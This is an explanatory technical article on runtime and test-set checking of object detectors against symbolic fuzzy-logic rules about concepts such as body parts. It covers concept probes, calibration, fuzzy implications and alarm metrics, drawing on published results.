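# Checking neural networks against symbolic rules about concepts, compared with testing and formal verification

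## What is a concept-level error, and how can one be looked for?

Checking a neural network against rules about concepts can reveal faults in a program that learned its task from examples. The method reads everyday concepts, such as "leg", from the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer, then compares them with that answer. Suppose a person stands behind a parked van with only their legs visible to a car's pedestrian detector. The detector reports nobody, yet partway through the network the numbers match the pattern that legs usually produce. This breaks the rule that a leg belongs to a person, so an engineer can tell that something went wrong after the network computed those numbers, without knowing what the picture shows.

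In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) found such cases in both detectors they checked, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. EfficientDet D1 sometimes missed a person when an object, the camera angle or the edge of the picture hid only a small part of the face.

### Networks, detectors and concepts

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is its activation. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, write the activations of layer $\ell$ as

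$$a^{(\ell)} = \sigma\left(W^{(\ell)} a^{(\ell-1)} + b^{(\ell)}\right),$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $b$ the constants, and $\sigma$ is the fixed function. In an image network the first layer is the pixels and the last is the output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on a training set, a collection of examples with the right answers attached, come close to those answers. Nobody decides in advance what an activation in a middle layer will stand for. Developers then measure the trained network on a test set, which holds examples that played no part in the training.

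An object detection network takes a picture and returns boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Human annotators have drawn boxes around the real people. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) uses the customary criterion that a network's box matches an annotator's box if the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. A real person without a matching box is a miss, or false negative, and a network's box that matches no person is a false positive.

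A concept is a property or thing that people have a word for, such as "leg", "red" or "octagonal", whether or not the network was trained to output it. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) also uses this definition by default, but cites a narrower one that admits only features important to the network's decision. Under the broader definition, an engineer may read "leg" from activations that have little influence on the output. Lee and colleagues also point out that relations between concepts constrain what a network may sensibly output. For example, a head is part of a person, so where there is a head there should be a person.

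A concept-level error is a fault in how a network represents concepts or connects them to its output. It can occur even when the output is correct. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) describes an image that a network still classifies as a stop sign although it no longer detects the concept "octagonal". Checking only the output would miss this error. A residual error is any error that remains in a trained network after the usual training and evaluation.

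### Why a good test score leaves errors behind

Training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, even one that has nothing to do with the label's meaning. Such a feature is called a shortcut. In the standard example, which *ShortcutProbe* (2025) repeats, a bird classifier recognises waterbirds by the water behind them. If the test pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, most of their waterbirds will also be on water, so the classifier will still score well. It is then hard to tell whether the network is robust or merely "right for the wrong reasons". *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows this pattern in classifiers trained on data that contained such shortcuts. All of them reached high accuracy on the training and validation data but did poorly on the minority groups for which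 the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

A detector can score well overall while often failing on rare cases. If 2 in 100 pedestrians are mostly hidden, a detector that misses half of those and finds everyone else still finds 99% of pedestrians. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) tested a real detector, YOLOv8x, on KITTI, a driving benchmark recorded in Germany. It missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians but 27% of the largely hidden ones.

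Some benchmarks leave out the hard cases. The usual test subset of CityPersons, a large pedestrian dataset, omits anyone less than 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues collected published results for ten detectors from 2018 to 2022. Miss rates on that subset, averaged over several confidence thresholds, were between about 9% and 11%. For heavily hidden pedestrians, the nine detectors with published figures had miss rates from 33% to 53%.

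How often detectors miss a partly hidden pedestrian also depends on which part is hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians with annotated joints. A hidden joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average, and a hidden joint in the head raised it by 4.7. So a rule that mentions only legs would flag nothing in many of the cases where detectors struggle most, because the legs are hidden. This is a reason to include more body parts in the rule, and the one that Schwalbe and colleagues tested covers eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles.

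Test results also apply only to the places and cameras the test set came from. When Onyenweaku and colleagues ran a KITTI-trained detector on 350 street scenes from Lagos, its score on a common 0-to-1 accuracy scale fell from 0.88 to 0.45. The two datasets differ in camera, crowding and annotation as well as in country, so the drop has no single known cause.

### Four combinations of output and rule

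A detector's output may be right or wrong, and a rule such as "if there is a leg, there is a person" may hold or fail, which gives four cases.

| | Rule kept | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Output right** | The detector draws a box around a pedestrian, and the leg reading lies inside the box. | The detector correctly reports nobody in a shop window, but the leg reading responds to a mannequin. |
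| **Output wrong** | The detector misses a pedestrian behind a van, and no leg reading responds. | The detector misses a pedestrian behind a van, although the leg reading responds. |

A rule check can reveal the wrong output in the bottom right cell but not the one in the bottom left, because a statement of the form "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. When the leg reading stays low, A is false and the rule holds whatever the detector reports. A more sensitive check helps only where there is at least a faint leg reading to pick up. Misses that the check can't reveal probably do occur. *DensePed-Lite* (2026) compares maps of where detectors respond in an image, and its baseline detector responded weakly or not at all to some pedestrians partly hidden by obstacles. Those maps are not concept readings, so they are only indirect evidence.

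The leg rule also can't catch false detections of people. If the detector draws a person box around a lamp post, B is true, so the rule holds. Catching that mistake requires a rule in the other direction, "a person should have a body part", which Schwalbe and colleagues tested separately.

Nobody yet knows, in general, what share of wrong outputs falls into each of the two bottom cells. The University of Lübeck's *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints*, an outline for a thesis project, poses this question. It also notes that the method has so far been demonstrated only on a very small scale.

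The top right cell includes two kinds of case. In the first, the leg reading is wrong but the detector works correctly, as may have happened with the mannequin. In the second, the network has a real concept-level error that happened not to make the output wrong, as with the stop sign that lost its octagon. Both are false alarms for a monitor meant to catch missed pedestrians, but the second is useful to an engineer debugging the network because it reveals an error that the output doesn't show.

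### Three ways of looking

A rule check evaluates a logical rule over a network's outputs and concept readings. It needs a rule from someone who knows the subject, and a reading for every concept in the rule that the network does not already output. These readings come from concept probes, which are small models trained on the network's activations while its weights stay fixed. Many rule checks also use fuzzy logic, in which truth values range from 0 to 1, so that the rule can use confidences directly. Training a probe requires labelled examples of the concept, but the check then needs no labels, so it can run on unlabelled images or the live feed from a car's camera. It returns a score for how well the image satisfies the rule or, once the score crosses a chosen threshold, an alarm. A runtime monitor is a program that raises such alarms while the network is in use, without access to the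 correct answer.

Conventional testing runs the network on chosen inputs and compares each output with the right one. It needs labelled inputs or some other test oracle, meaning a way to decide whether an output is right. It returns a count of failures and the inputs that caused them. A labelled test can expose a miss from either of the bottom cells, because it does not depend on what the inner layers registered. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists other difficulties with testing: the problem domain is very large, an oracle is hard to obtain, and there is no reliable criterion for when to stop. Some testers try to supply that criterion with structural coverage, which measures how much of the network's inner structure the tests have exercised.

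Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a specification holds for every input in a defined set. It needs the specification in exact terms, and the one that researchers use most is robustness, the demand that small changes to an input leave the output as it was. For an image $x$ that a network $f$ assigns to class $y$, Dankworth and colleagues write it as

$$\forall x' \in \mathrm{Nbhd}(x): f(x') = y,$$

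which means that every image $x'$ in a small neighbourhood of $x$ keeps the class $y$. A successful attempt returns either a proof, which covers far more images than anyone could test one by one, or a counterexample, an image in the neighbourhood that breaks the specification. The hard part is the specification. "Contains a half-hidden pedestrian" has no known definition in terms of pixels. And if the network already misses the pedestrian in $x$, a proof that nothing changes nearby guarantees only that it goes on missing them.

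### How to measure an alarm

A rule check that raises alarms is a detector of the network's errors, so the usual measures for detectors apply to it. Suppose a pedestrian detector processes 1,000 images and misses somebody in 100 of them, so the base rate of errors is 10%. A rule check raises an alarm on 150 of the images. The pedestrian detector missed somebody in 60 of those, and the other 90 are false alarms.

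- Precision is the share of alarms that are true, here 60/150 = 0.40.
- Recall is the share of errors that set off an alarm, here 60/100 = 0.60.
- The false alarm rate is the share of error-free images that set off an alarm, here 90/900 = 0.10.

The false alarm rate is easy to misread. Only 10% of the good images set off an alarm, but 60% of the alarms are false.

The F-score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ in one number. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) gives the general form,

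$$F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, precision and recall count equally, and the example scores 0.48. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to recall and a smaller one gives more weight to precision, so the same rule check has an F10 of 0.60 and an F0.1 of 0.40. Schwalbe and colleagues report all three.

These numbers hold for one alarm threshold. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate over all thresholds, and the area under it, the AUC, summarizes the curve in one number. Bandeira and colleagues interpret the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two images with a miss have alarm scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three images without one have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Five of the six possible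 pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The AUC doesn't account for the base rate, which strongly affects precision. If only 10 of the 1,000 images contain a miss, and the recall stays at 0.60 and the false alarm rate at 0.10, the rule check raises 6 true alarms and 99 false ones. Its precision drops from 0.40 to 0.06. The AUC doesn't change, which is why Bandeira and colleagues warn that ROC curves can mislead when one class is rare.

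Base rates vary widely in the experiments of Schwalbe and colleagues. In their test on whole images, 27.7% of the images counted as faulty. In their test for invented people, 1.60% of the boxes predicted by Mask R-CNN were wrong, compared with 0.03% for EfficientDet D1. At 0.03%, a rule check with the recall and false alarm rate of the example would be right in fewer than 1 in 500 of its alarms. A high base rate can make even a poor check score well. At 27.7%, a program that raised an alarm on every image would have an F1 of 0.43 and an F10 of 0.975, so an F10 at this base rate means little unless it is compared with 0.975.

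## How does a rule check read concepts from a trained network and score a rule?

To check a rule about body parts, Schwalbe and colleagues attached a small probe for each part to a layer of the pedestrian detector. They combined the probes' outputs with the detector's boxes in a logical formula and computed how badly each pixel breaks the formula. They describe this as the first method to check rules of predicate logic (logic with "for all" and "there is") on an unmodified network, using concepts that the network does not output.

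### One probe per body part

Most layers of an image network keep the layout of the picture. Their activations form a grid, usually coarser than the pixels, and each grid position holds a list of numbers, one for each channel of the layer. If $z_k(p)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, the probe for a concept $c$ computes

$$\mathrm{Is}_c(p) = s\Big(b + \sum_k w_k\, z_k(p)\Big), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

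Training the probe sets the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$. The sigmoid function $s$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For example, a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 2.2 gives 0.9. Engineers call the weighted sum a 1×1 convolution because the weights are the same at every position. The output is a concept mask, a coarse map with high values where the probe finds, say, a leg. Interpolation then enlarges the mask to the size of the picture.

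Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, developed this probe from an earlier method, Net2Vec, and kept it simple so that it would stay interpretable. A larger probe could learn to recognise legs from visual details that the detector itself never combines into a leg, so its output would be poor evidence about the detector. Net2Vec performed poorly on parts of objects, where its masks overlapped the labelled ones by less than 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A mask that marks every pixel can match that score. Schwalbe improved on this mostly with better training settings, such as a different loss and smaller batches.

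The best layer to read from depends on the concept. In Mask R-CNN, Schwalbe and colleagues read legs, ankles and eyes from layer 3 and arms and wrists from layer 4. In EfficientDet D1, they used layers 4 to 6.

### Labels drawn from skeletons

The probes need training pictures with the body parts marked. Schwalbe and colleagues used COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs whose annotators marked people's joints but did not outline their limbs, so they drew the masks with a program. A leg is a line from hip to knee to ankle, an arm is a line from shoulder to elbow to wrist, and an eye, wrist or ankle is a filled circle. The width of each line and circle is 5% of the person's estimated height. Joints marked as hidden count as absent.

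This saved a great deal of labelling, but the masks are stick figures, so a probe that traced the outline of a leg perfectly would still disagree with its label. Schwalbe and colleagues also trained and tested each concept's probe only on pictures that contain the concept. The scores therefore don't measure how often a leg probe responds in pictures without legs, where a monitor would raise some of its false alarms.

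Schwalbe and colleagues also expect a probe to need only a few additional labels. Their experiments don't test this, because they used COCO, in which Schwalbe counted more than 10,000 training annotations for each body part.

### Choosing a loss and calibrating the readings

A rule that uses confidences directly needs them to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right. For example, among all the pixels where the model's confidence in a leg is near 0.9, about 90% should show a leg. Calibration turned out to depend heavily on the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

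For a pixel with label $m$ (1 on the concept, 0 elsewhere) and reading $r$, the standard loss is the binary cross-entropy,

$$-\big[\,m \log r + (1-m)\log(1-r)\,\big],$$

averaged over the pixels. Schwalbe's earlier work used the Dice loss instead, which measures overlap over a whole picture:

$$1 - \frac{2\sum m\,r}{\sum m + \sum r}.$$

The Dice loss works well for concepts that fill only a small part of the picture. Net2Vec handled such concepts by giving their pixels extra weight in the cross-entropy. Both methods distort the confidences. Schwalbe and colleagues grouped the readings of the Mask R-CNN probes by value and compared each group's average reading with the share of its pixels that belonged to the concept. They chose plain cross-entropy, for which the largest gap in any group, averaged over the probes, was 0.146, compared with 0.621 for Dice and 0.879 for weighted cross-entropy.

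They then calibrated the probes further with a Laplace approximation. Ordinary training ends with one set of weights, although slightly different weights would fit the data almost as well. The Laplace approximation describes this uncertainty by a bell curve around the trained weights, which is wide in directions where a change hardly raises the loss. The calibrated reading is an average over all the weights under the curve. If the probe's weighted sum then has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$, a standard formula for the average is

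$$s\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

With $\mu = 2.2$ and no uncertainty, the reading is 0.90, and with $v = 4$ it drops to 0.80. The method requires no change to the detector and needs little compute because a probe has few weights.

Calibration gave a small gain, and the choice of loss mattered more. Calibration reduced the largest gap from 0.146 to 0.140 for plain cross-entropy and from 0.621 to 0.451 for Dice. The calibrated Dice gap is still about three times the uncalibrated cross-entropy gap. Schwalbe and colleagues calibrated only the probes, not the detectors' own person confidences.

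### How good are the readings?

To score a probe, Schwalbe and colleagues used a cut-off to turn its mask into a yes-or-no map, then compared that map with the labelled masks. They divided the area the two share by the area covered by either, with both areas summed over all pictures. A perfect match scores 1. The table gives this score for a cut-off of 0.5 and, in brackets, for the cut-off that worked best on separate validation pictures.

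| Concept | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.424 (0.436) | 0.296 (0.340) |
| Leg | 0.264 (0.326) | 0.246 (0.310) |
| Arm | 0.254 (0.330) | 0.242 (0.305) |
| Ankle | 0.132 (0.210) | 0.059 (0.142) |
| Wrist | 0.119 (0.184) | 0.069 (0.150) |

These overlaps are low. If the predicted and labelled masks have equal areas, an overlap of 0.264 means that they share about 42% of that area, and 0.059 means about 11%. Part of the shortfall comes from the stick-figure labels and the coarse grid, on which a wrist may be smaller than a single position. Some of the error is also acceptable in a monitor, because detecting a leg in roughly the right place is enough to flag a person the network may have missed. But at the default cut-off, the wrist and ankle probes of EfficientDet D1 add more noise than information, and the rule gives them the same weight as the other probes.

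Averaged over the five concepts on Mask R-CNN, plain cross-entropy gives a higher overlap than Dice at the tuned cut-off (0.297 against 0.265) but a lower one at a cut-off of 0.5 (0.239 against 0.263).

### The rule as a formula

The rule "body parts belong to a person" becomes a statement about one pixel $p$:

$$F(p) = \mathrm{IsBodyPart}(p) \rightarrow \mathrm{IsPartOfAPerson}(p).$$

The left side is an OR over the five probes: $p$ shows an eye, or an arm, or a wrist, or a leg, or an ankle. The right side is

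$$\exists q:\ \mathrm{Is}_{\mathrm{person}}(q) \wedge \mathrm{CloseBy}(p,q),$$

which means that some pixel $q$ near $p$ belongs to a detected person. To get $\mathrm{Is}_{\mathrm{person}}$, Schwalbe and colleagues filled each person box with the detector's confidence in it and combined overlapping boxes with OR. A pixel inside a single box with confidence 0.2 thus has the person value 0.2.

The rule has a nearness condition because the concept masks are coarse. An enlarged leg mask often spills over the edge of the person's box, and without some tolerance every spill would break the rule. Schwalbe and colleagues tried one version that fades smoothly with distance inside a window of 25 by 25 pixels, and another that shrinks all the masks to the coarsest grid. Both helped somewhat, but the first took a lot of memory and the second lost detail. In their main experiments they therefore allowed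 no tolerance, so $p$ itself must lie in a person box, and relied on a later smoothing step to deal with the spills.

### AND, OR and "if" for values between 0 and 1

The formula now has to work with numbers such as 0.9 and 0.2. Ordinary Boolean logic needs a cut-off, so values of 0.5 or more count as true and the rest as false. Fuzzy logic uses the numbers directly. It computes NOT $a$ as $1-a$ and has three standard systems for AND and OR.

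| Logic | $a$ AND $b$ | $a$ OR $b$ | "not $a$, or $b$" | Residuated implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | both at least 0.5 | either at least 0.5 | $a$ below 0.5, or $b$ at least 0.5 | the same |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0, a+b-1)$ | $\min(1, a+b)$ | $\min(1, 1-a+b)$ | the same |
| Gödel | $\min(a,b)$ | $\max(a,b)$ | $\max(1-a, b)$ | 1 if $a \le b$, otherwise $b$ |
| Product | $ab$ | $a+b-ab$ | $1-a+ab$ | 1 if $a \le b$, otherwise $b/a$ |

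The last two columns define "if $a$, then $b$" in different ways. The fourth column extends the Boolean definition, "not $a$, or $b$", to fuzzy values. The fifth column gives the residuated implication, which is the largest truth value $c$ for which "$a$ AND $c$" does not exceed $b$. In product logic, this is the ratio $b/a$.

Take a pixel with a leg reading of 0.9, an arm reading of 0.1 and a person value of 0.2, and set the other readings to 0. The alarm value is the truth value of "the rule is broken", or 1 minus the truth value of the rule. With "not $a$, or $b$":

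| Logic | Body part (leg OR arm) | Truth of the rule | Alarm value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | true | false | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\min(1, 0.9+0.1) = 1$ | $\min(1, 1-1+0.2) = 0.2$ | 0.8 |
| Gödel | $\max(0.9, 0.1) = 0.9$ | $\max(0.1, 0.2) = 0.2$ | 0.8 |
| Product | $0.9+0.1-0.09 = 0.91$ | $1-0.91+0.91 \times 0.2 = 0.272$ | 0.728 |

All four indicate a problem here, but their results differ when the readings are less clear. Suppose all five probes read 0.2 and the detector reports nobody. Under Łukasiewicz logic, the five readings add up to 1, so the alarm is also 1. Product logic gives 0.67 and Gödel logic only 0.2. If the readings were exact probabilities, Gödel's OR would be right for body parts that always appear together, the product version for parts that appear independently, and Łukasiewicz's for parts that never appear together, but the limbs on a real body fit none of these cases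 very well.

Boolean logic discards the most information. A leg reading of 0.51 with a person value of 0.49 yields an alarm of 1, although both numbers are close to 0.5. The same pixel gets 0.51 under Gödel logic, 0.26 under product logic and 0.02 under Łukasiewicz logic. At a cut-off of 0.5, Gödel logic raises the same pixel alarms as Boolean logic, apart from ties.

### Why the ratio form raises false alarms

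Most pixels in a street scene show road, sky or walls, and their readings are close to 0 but not exactly 0. If the leg reading is 0.02 and the person value is 0.001, nothing is wrong, but "not $a$, or $b$" still gives an alarm value of about 0.02 in all three fuzzy logics.

The ratio form gives the rule a truth value of $0.001/0.02 = 0.05$, and so an alarm value of 0.95. Gödel's residuated implication does worse, with an alarm value of 0.999. Both compare the readings only with each other, so they give a high alarm value because the leg reading is 20 times the person reading, even though the leg reading is negligible. Łukasiewicz logic avoids this problem because its two implications coincide, as *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) points out.

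Schwalbe and colleagues tried to make the residuated forms usable by setting every concept reading below 0.005 to 0. This would not help with the pixel above, and in practice the monitors still raised many false alarms. The researchers used "not $a$, or $b$" from then on.

### From pixels to an alarm

The pixel monitor is $M(p) = 1 - F(p)$, and it raises an alarm wherever $M(p)$ reaches a threshold. It shows where in the picture the problem is, so a car could ignore an alarm far from its path. However, it can respond only where a probe finds a body part, so if the detector misses a whole person, the monitor raises no alarm on the torso.

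To judge a whole picture or a region, the check must combine the pixel values into one number, using fuzzy versions of "for all" and "there is". "There is a pixel with an alarm" can be expressed as an OR over all pixels, but the result depends on which fuzzy OR is used. Łukasiewicz's OR adds the values and caps the sum at 1, so many tiny values can make the statement count as fully true. In a picture of 400 by 400 pixels, which has 160,000 pixels, alarm values of 0.0001 everywhere add up to 16, which is capped at 1. An average can be far too low. If 1,600 pixels have the value 0.9 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.009. Schwalbe and colleagues took the maximum, which is Gödel's OR and gives the lowest value of any fuzzy OR.

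For "the rule holds at all pixels", the researchers used the average over pixels because they wanted to measure how well the rule holds overall. This gives a consistency score for each picture, and averaging those scores over the test set gives one for the network. The score depends on which pixels are averaged. If the rule fails completely in a region that fills 1% of the picture, the average over that region is 0. The average over the whole picture of "if the pixel is in the region, the rule holds" is 0.99, because that statement counts as true at every pixel outside the region.

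The simple image monitor is the largest $M(p)$ in the picture, so one stray pixel can trigger an alarm. The smoothed monitor first averages $M$ over every window of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a head in the test pictures, and then takes the largest average. A stray pixel with the value 1 adds less than 0.001 to a window's average. A patch of 27 by 27 pixels at 0.8 gives an average of 0.54, which triggers an alarm at a threshold of 0.5.

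Schwalbe and colleagues used the same windows to decide which pictures really contained a fault. A pixel counts as missed if it lies in an annotator's person box but its person value is too low, and a picture counts as faulty if at least half the pixels in some window are missed. The base rate of 27.7% applies only to 33-pixel windows. With 9-pixel windows, 70.3% of the 2,693 test pictures were faulty, and this rose to 95.0% when a single missed pixel was enough. If the detector's box is slightly too small, it leaves missed pixels along its edge, so "faulty" does not always mean that the detector overlooked somebody.

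The rule for invented people works box by box. For the detector's $i$-th person box it requires that some pixel in the box shows a body part:

$$\big(\exists p: \mathrm{Is}_{\mathrm{person},i}(p)\big) \rightarrow \big(\exists p: \mathrm{Is}_{\mathrm{person},i}(p) \wedge \mathrm{IsBodyPart}(p)\big).$$

The whole check takes one pass through the detector and a few operations on the masks that need little compute. Choosing a good alarm threshold requires annotated validation pictures, because the best threshold was consistently different from 0.5.

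### Rules about ordinary outputs, and rules in the training loss

A rule needs no probes if the network already outputs the labels it relates. This is true of the 243 rules in ROAD-R, a dataset of driving videos with 41 labels for road users, their actions and their locations. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2023) gives two simple examples: whatever is moving is a car, and nothing is both moving and stopped. For a box with confidences of 0.1 for "car", 0.7 for "moving" and 0.3 for "stopped", Gödel logic gives the first rule a truth value of 0.3 and the second 0.7.

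This kind of check avoids the errors of probes, but it covers only concepts that someone labeled before training, and it can find only contradictions among the final outputs. If a detector has no "leg" output, for example, the check can't reveal that the network detected a leg internally but failed to report the person.

Stoian and colleagues also added 1 minus the rules' average truth value to the training loss, to push the network towards obeying the rules. This helped most when labels were scarce. With 20% of the labelled data, the Gödel version raised the detector's score (mean average precision) from 26.81 to 30.76. With all the data, it lowered the score from 33.39 to 32.16, while the Łukasiewicz version raised it to 34.42. *LOGICSEG* (2023) similarly turns rules into a loss for networks that assign a class to every pixel.

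Fuzzy logic makes a rule usable for training, which depends on calculating how a small change in each confidence would change the loss. Boolean truth values don't allow this because they jump instead of changing gradually. The choice of implication also affects training. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) shows that the slope of a residuated implication is zero whenever $a \le b$, which covers at least half of all possible pairs of values, so the network learns nothing from those cases.

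A rule check measures a trained network without changing it. The same formula can be used as a training loss, which changes the network. If the network was trained on the rule, a low number of breaches is partly a result of that training, so the check is no longer an independent test.

A separate network can also be trained to recognise the concepts, but Dankworth and colleagues object to the extra training this takes. It also changes what the check measures. If the separate network finds a leg and the detector finds no person, their outputs conflict, but this doesn't show what the detector registered.

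### Newer readings and what they cost

COCO has no labels for most concepts, so Dankworth and colleagues generated their own labelled pictures. For handwritten digits, they drew 1,500 pictures of each of six shapes, such as lines and circles. For German traffic signs, they produced 7,227 pictures that each combine a shape, a colour scheme and a symbol at random, including blue, diamond-shaped stop signs. They used unrealistic combinations because real stop signs are the only octagonal signs and the only ones with the word "STOP", so a probe trained on photographs could not tell those two concepts apart.

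These probes classify a whole picture instead of producing a mask. For each concept, Dankworth and colleagues trained five linear probes and averaged their weights. They calibrated the probes by temperature scaling, which divides the weighted sum by one fitted constant before applying the sigmoid. This method is simpler than a Laplace approximation.

The probes read some concepts much more reliably than others. Across five network types, their F1 was at least 0.988 for "octagon" and "red", but ranged from 0.196 to 0.904 for the "STOP" lettering. The stop-sign rule requires all three concepts for a stop sign, and requires a stop sign whenever all three are present, so a wrong reading of any one concept can break it. If the probe misses the lettering on a real stop sign that the network classifies correctly, the check wrongly reports that the network broke the rule "a stop sign has the word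 STOP".

Labelling concepts in computer code can take almost no manual work. In a second experiment, Dankworth and colleagues attached probes to a small language model that looks for security holes in C programs. A parser, which analyses the structure of code, labelled 3,000 functions for five concepts, such as a missing check on the result of a memory request. The probes reached an AUC between 0.918 and 0.951. No such parser exists for ideas in ordinary prose. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trains probes on text that a language model wrote for the purpose, and still needs manual annotation for each concept. Its test examples come from the same generator as its training examples, which may inflate the scores.

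In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on one image classifier, using 50 labelled photographs that showed the object and 50 that did not. Ordinary whole-picture probes were right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with random ones, accuracy fell to 55%. Much of what the probes had learned was evidently the setting, such as the road around a car.

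Probes trained on outlines of the object, with the same weights at every position, were less accurate on normal pictures, at 73%, but the most accurate on the altered ones, at 61%. This favours the probes of Schwalbe and colleagues, which are of this type, although 61% is still low. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained probes without any pictures of the target object, using pictures that an ordinary probe had mistaken for it. These probes still reached 74%, against 81% for the ordinary probes in that comparison. High accuracy on a small balanced test set is therefore weak evidence that a probe reads the intended concept.

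Outlines used to take more work to produce than other labels, but that has changed quickly. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta, takes the name of a concept and marks every instance of it in a picture. It handles common things without extra training and benefits from fine-tuning in specialised fields. *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026) combines SAM 3 with the language model GPT-4o-mini to produce concept masks automatically, and uses them to guide the training of a classifier. When a name is too vague, as often happens in medicine, *Mask to Concept* (2026) uses a few hand-drawn masks to search for a suitable internal description of the concept, and improves it as a person corrects the results. An engineer could train the leg probe on such masks instead of stick figures, which should remove one cause of the low overlaps, but no published rule check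 appears to have tried this.

Yes-or-no labels for whole pictures are even easier to automate, but also easier to get wrong. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two common substitutes for human annotators: measuring the similarity between a picture and the name of a concept, and asking a vision-language model whether the concept is present. The baseline in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses the second method, but the prompt also gives the model the picture's class. That would be a serious flaw in a rule check, because a model told that the picture shows a stop sign may answer "octagonal" based on the class alone. A probe trained on those answers would learn to repeat the class, so the rule that stop signs are octagonal would hold almost by construction.

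The same baseline counts an unusable answer as "absent", which causes a subtler problem. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which takes its labels from an object detector, recommends treating any concept that nobody asked about as unknown. On a vocabulary of 4,751 concepts, this choice changed the final classification accuracy by only 0.47 percentage points. But a rule check depends on the individual readings, and if a probe had learned to report visible legs as absent, the rule would not be applied to the images where it should be.

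Other methods find the concepts first and name them afterwards. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that represents activations with many units, only a few of which are active at a time. The units have no labels, and matching them to named concepts still required labelled pictures. Used as masks for 150 kinds of thing, the units scored 0.399 on a 0-to-1 measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, while two vision-language models scored 0.302 and 0.098. *CE-FAM* (2025) needs no annotated concepts because it learns to translate a classifier's activations into the vector space of a vision-language model. However, any confusion in that space, such as between a circle and an octagon, carries over into the rule.

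## What do rule checks find on a test set?

Engineers can run a rule check over a whole test set before a network goes into use. They can average the results into a score for the network, rank the pictures by how badly each one breaks the rule and inspect the worst, or try to locate the part of the network that causes a fault. A person still has to look at a breach to tell whether the network made an error.

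### A score for the whole network

Schwalbe and colleagues scored both of their detectors on the rule that body parts belong to a person. The score is the rule's average truth value over the pixels of the COCO test images. The table lists the score for uncalibrated probes, with the score for calibrated probes in brackets.

| Logic | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.994 (0.994) | 0.988 (0.985) |
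| Łukasiewicz | 0.992 (0.991) | 0.981 (0.975) |
| Product | 0.992 (0.991) | 0.982 (0.977) |

All the scores are close to 1 because most pixels show no body part, and where the body-part reading is near 0, the rule is almost fully true whatever the detector's output. A detector that never detected a person would have a person value of 0 everywhere, so the rule's truth value at each pixel would be 1 minus the body-part reading. If those readings averaged 0.03, the detector would score 0.97 despite being useless.

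The rule score's distance from 1 is easier to interpret. It is 2 to 2.8 times as large for EfficientDet D1 as for Mask R-CNN, depending on the logic and the calibration. Mask R-CNN, which is about three times larger, also did better on a labelled test, where its person boxes overlapped the annotators' boxes by 0.810, compared with 0.684 for EfficientDet D1. The rule score and the labelled test ranked the two detectors in the same order, but two detectors are too few to show whether the two measures usually agree.

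Differences this small can also have causes other than faults in the network. In product logic, a pixel with body-part reading $a$ and person value $b$ has the alarm value $a(1-b)$. A leg reading of 0.9 inside a correct box with confidence 0.6 gives 0.36, so a detector with low confidences loses points even on people it found. Calibrating the probes lowered EfficientDet D1's scores by 0.003 to 0.006, probably because the Laplace approximation moves every reading towards 0.5, which slightly raises the near-zero readings on a huge number of background pixels. The smallest gap between the two detectors is also 0.006. Comparing two networks therefore requires the same logic and calibration, and even then each network has its own probes, which differ in quality.

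A score can count only the cases in which the rule's premise holds, so that the background doesn't dominate it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Delplanque, Genevès and Layaïda, 2026) does this with the Rule Violation Score. If the data contain no exceptions to a rule, the score is the number of times the model's predictions contradict it. If the data do contain exceptions, the score is the contradiction rate among the predictions divided by the rate in the data, so a score of 3 means that the model contradicts the rule three times as often as the data do.

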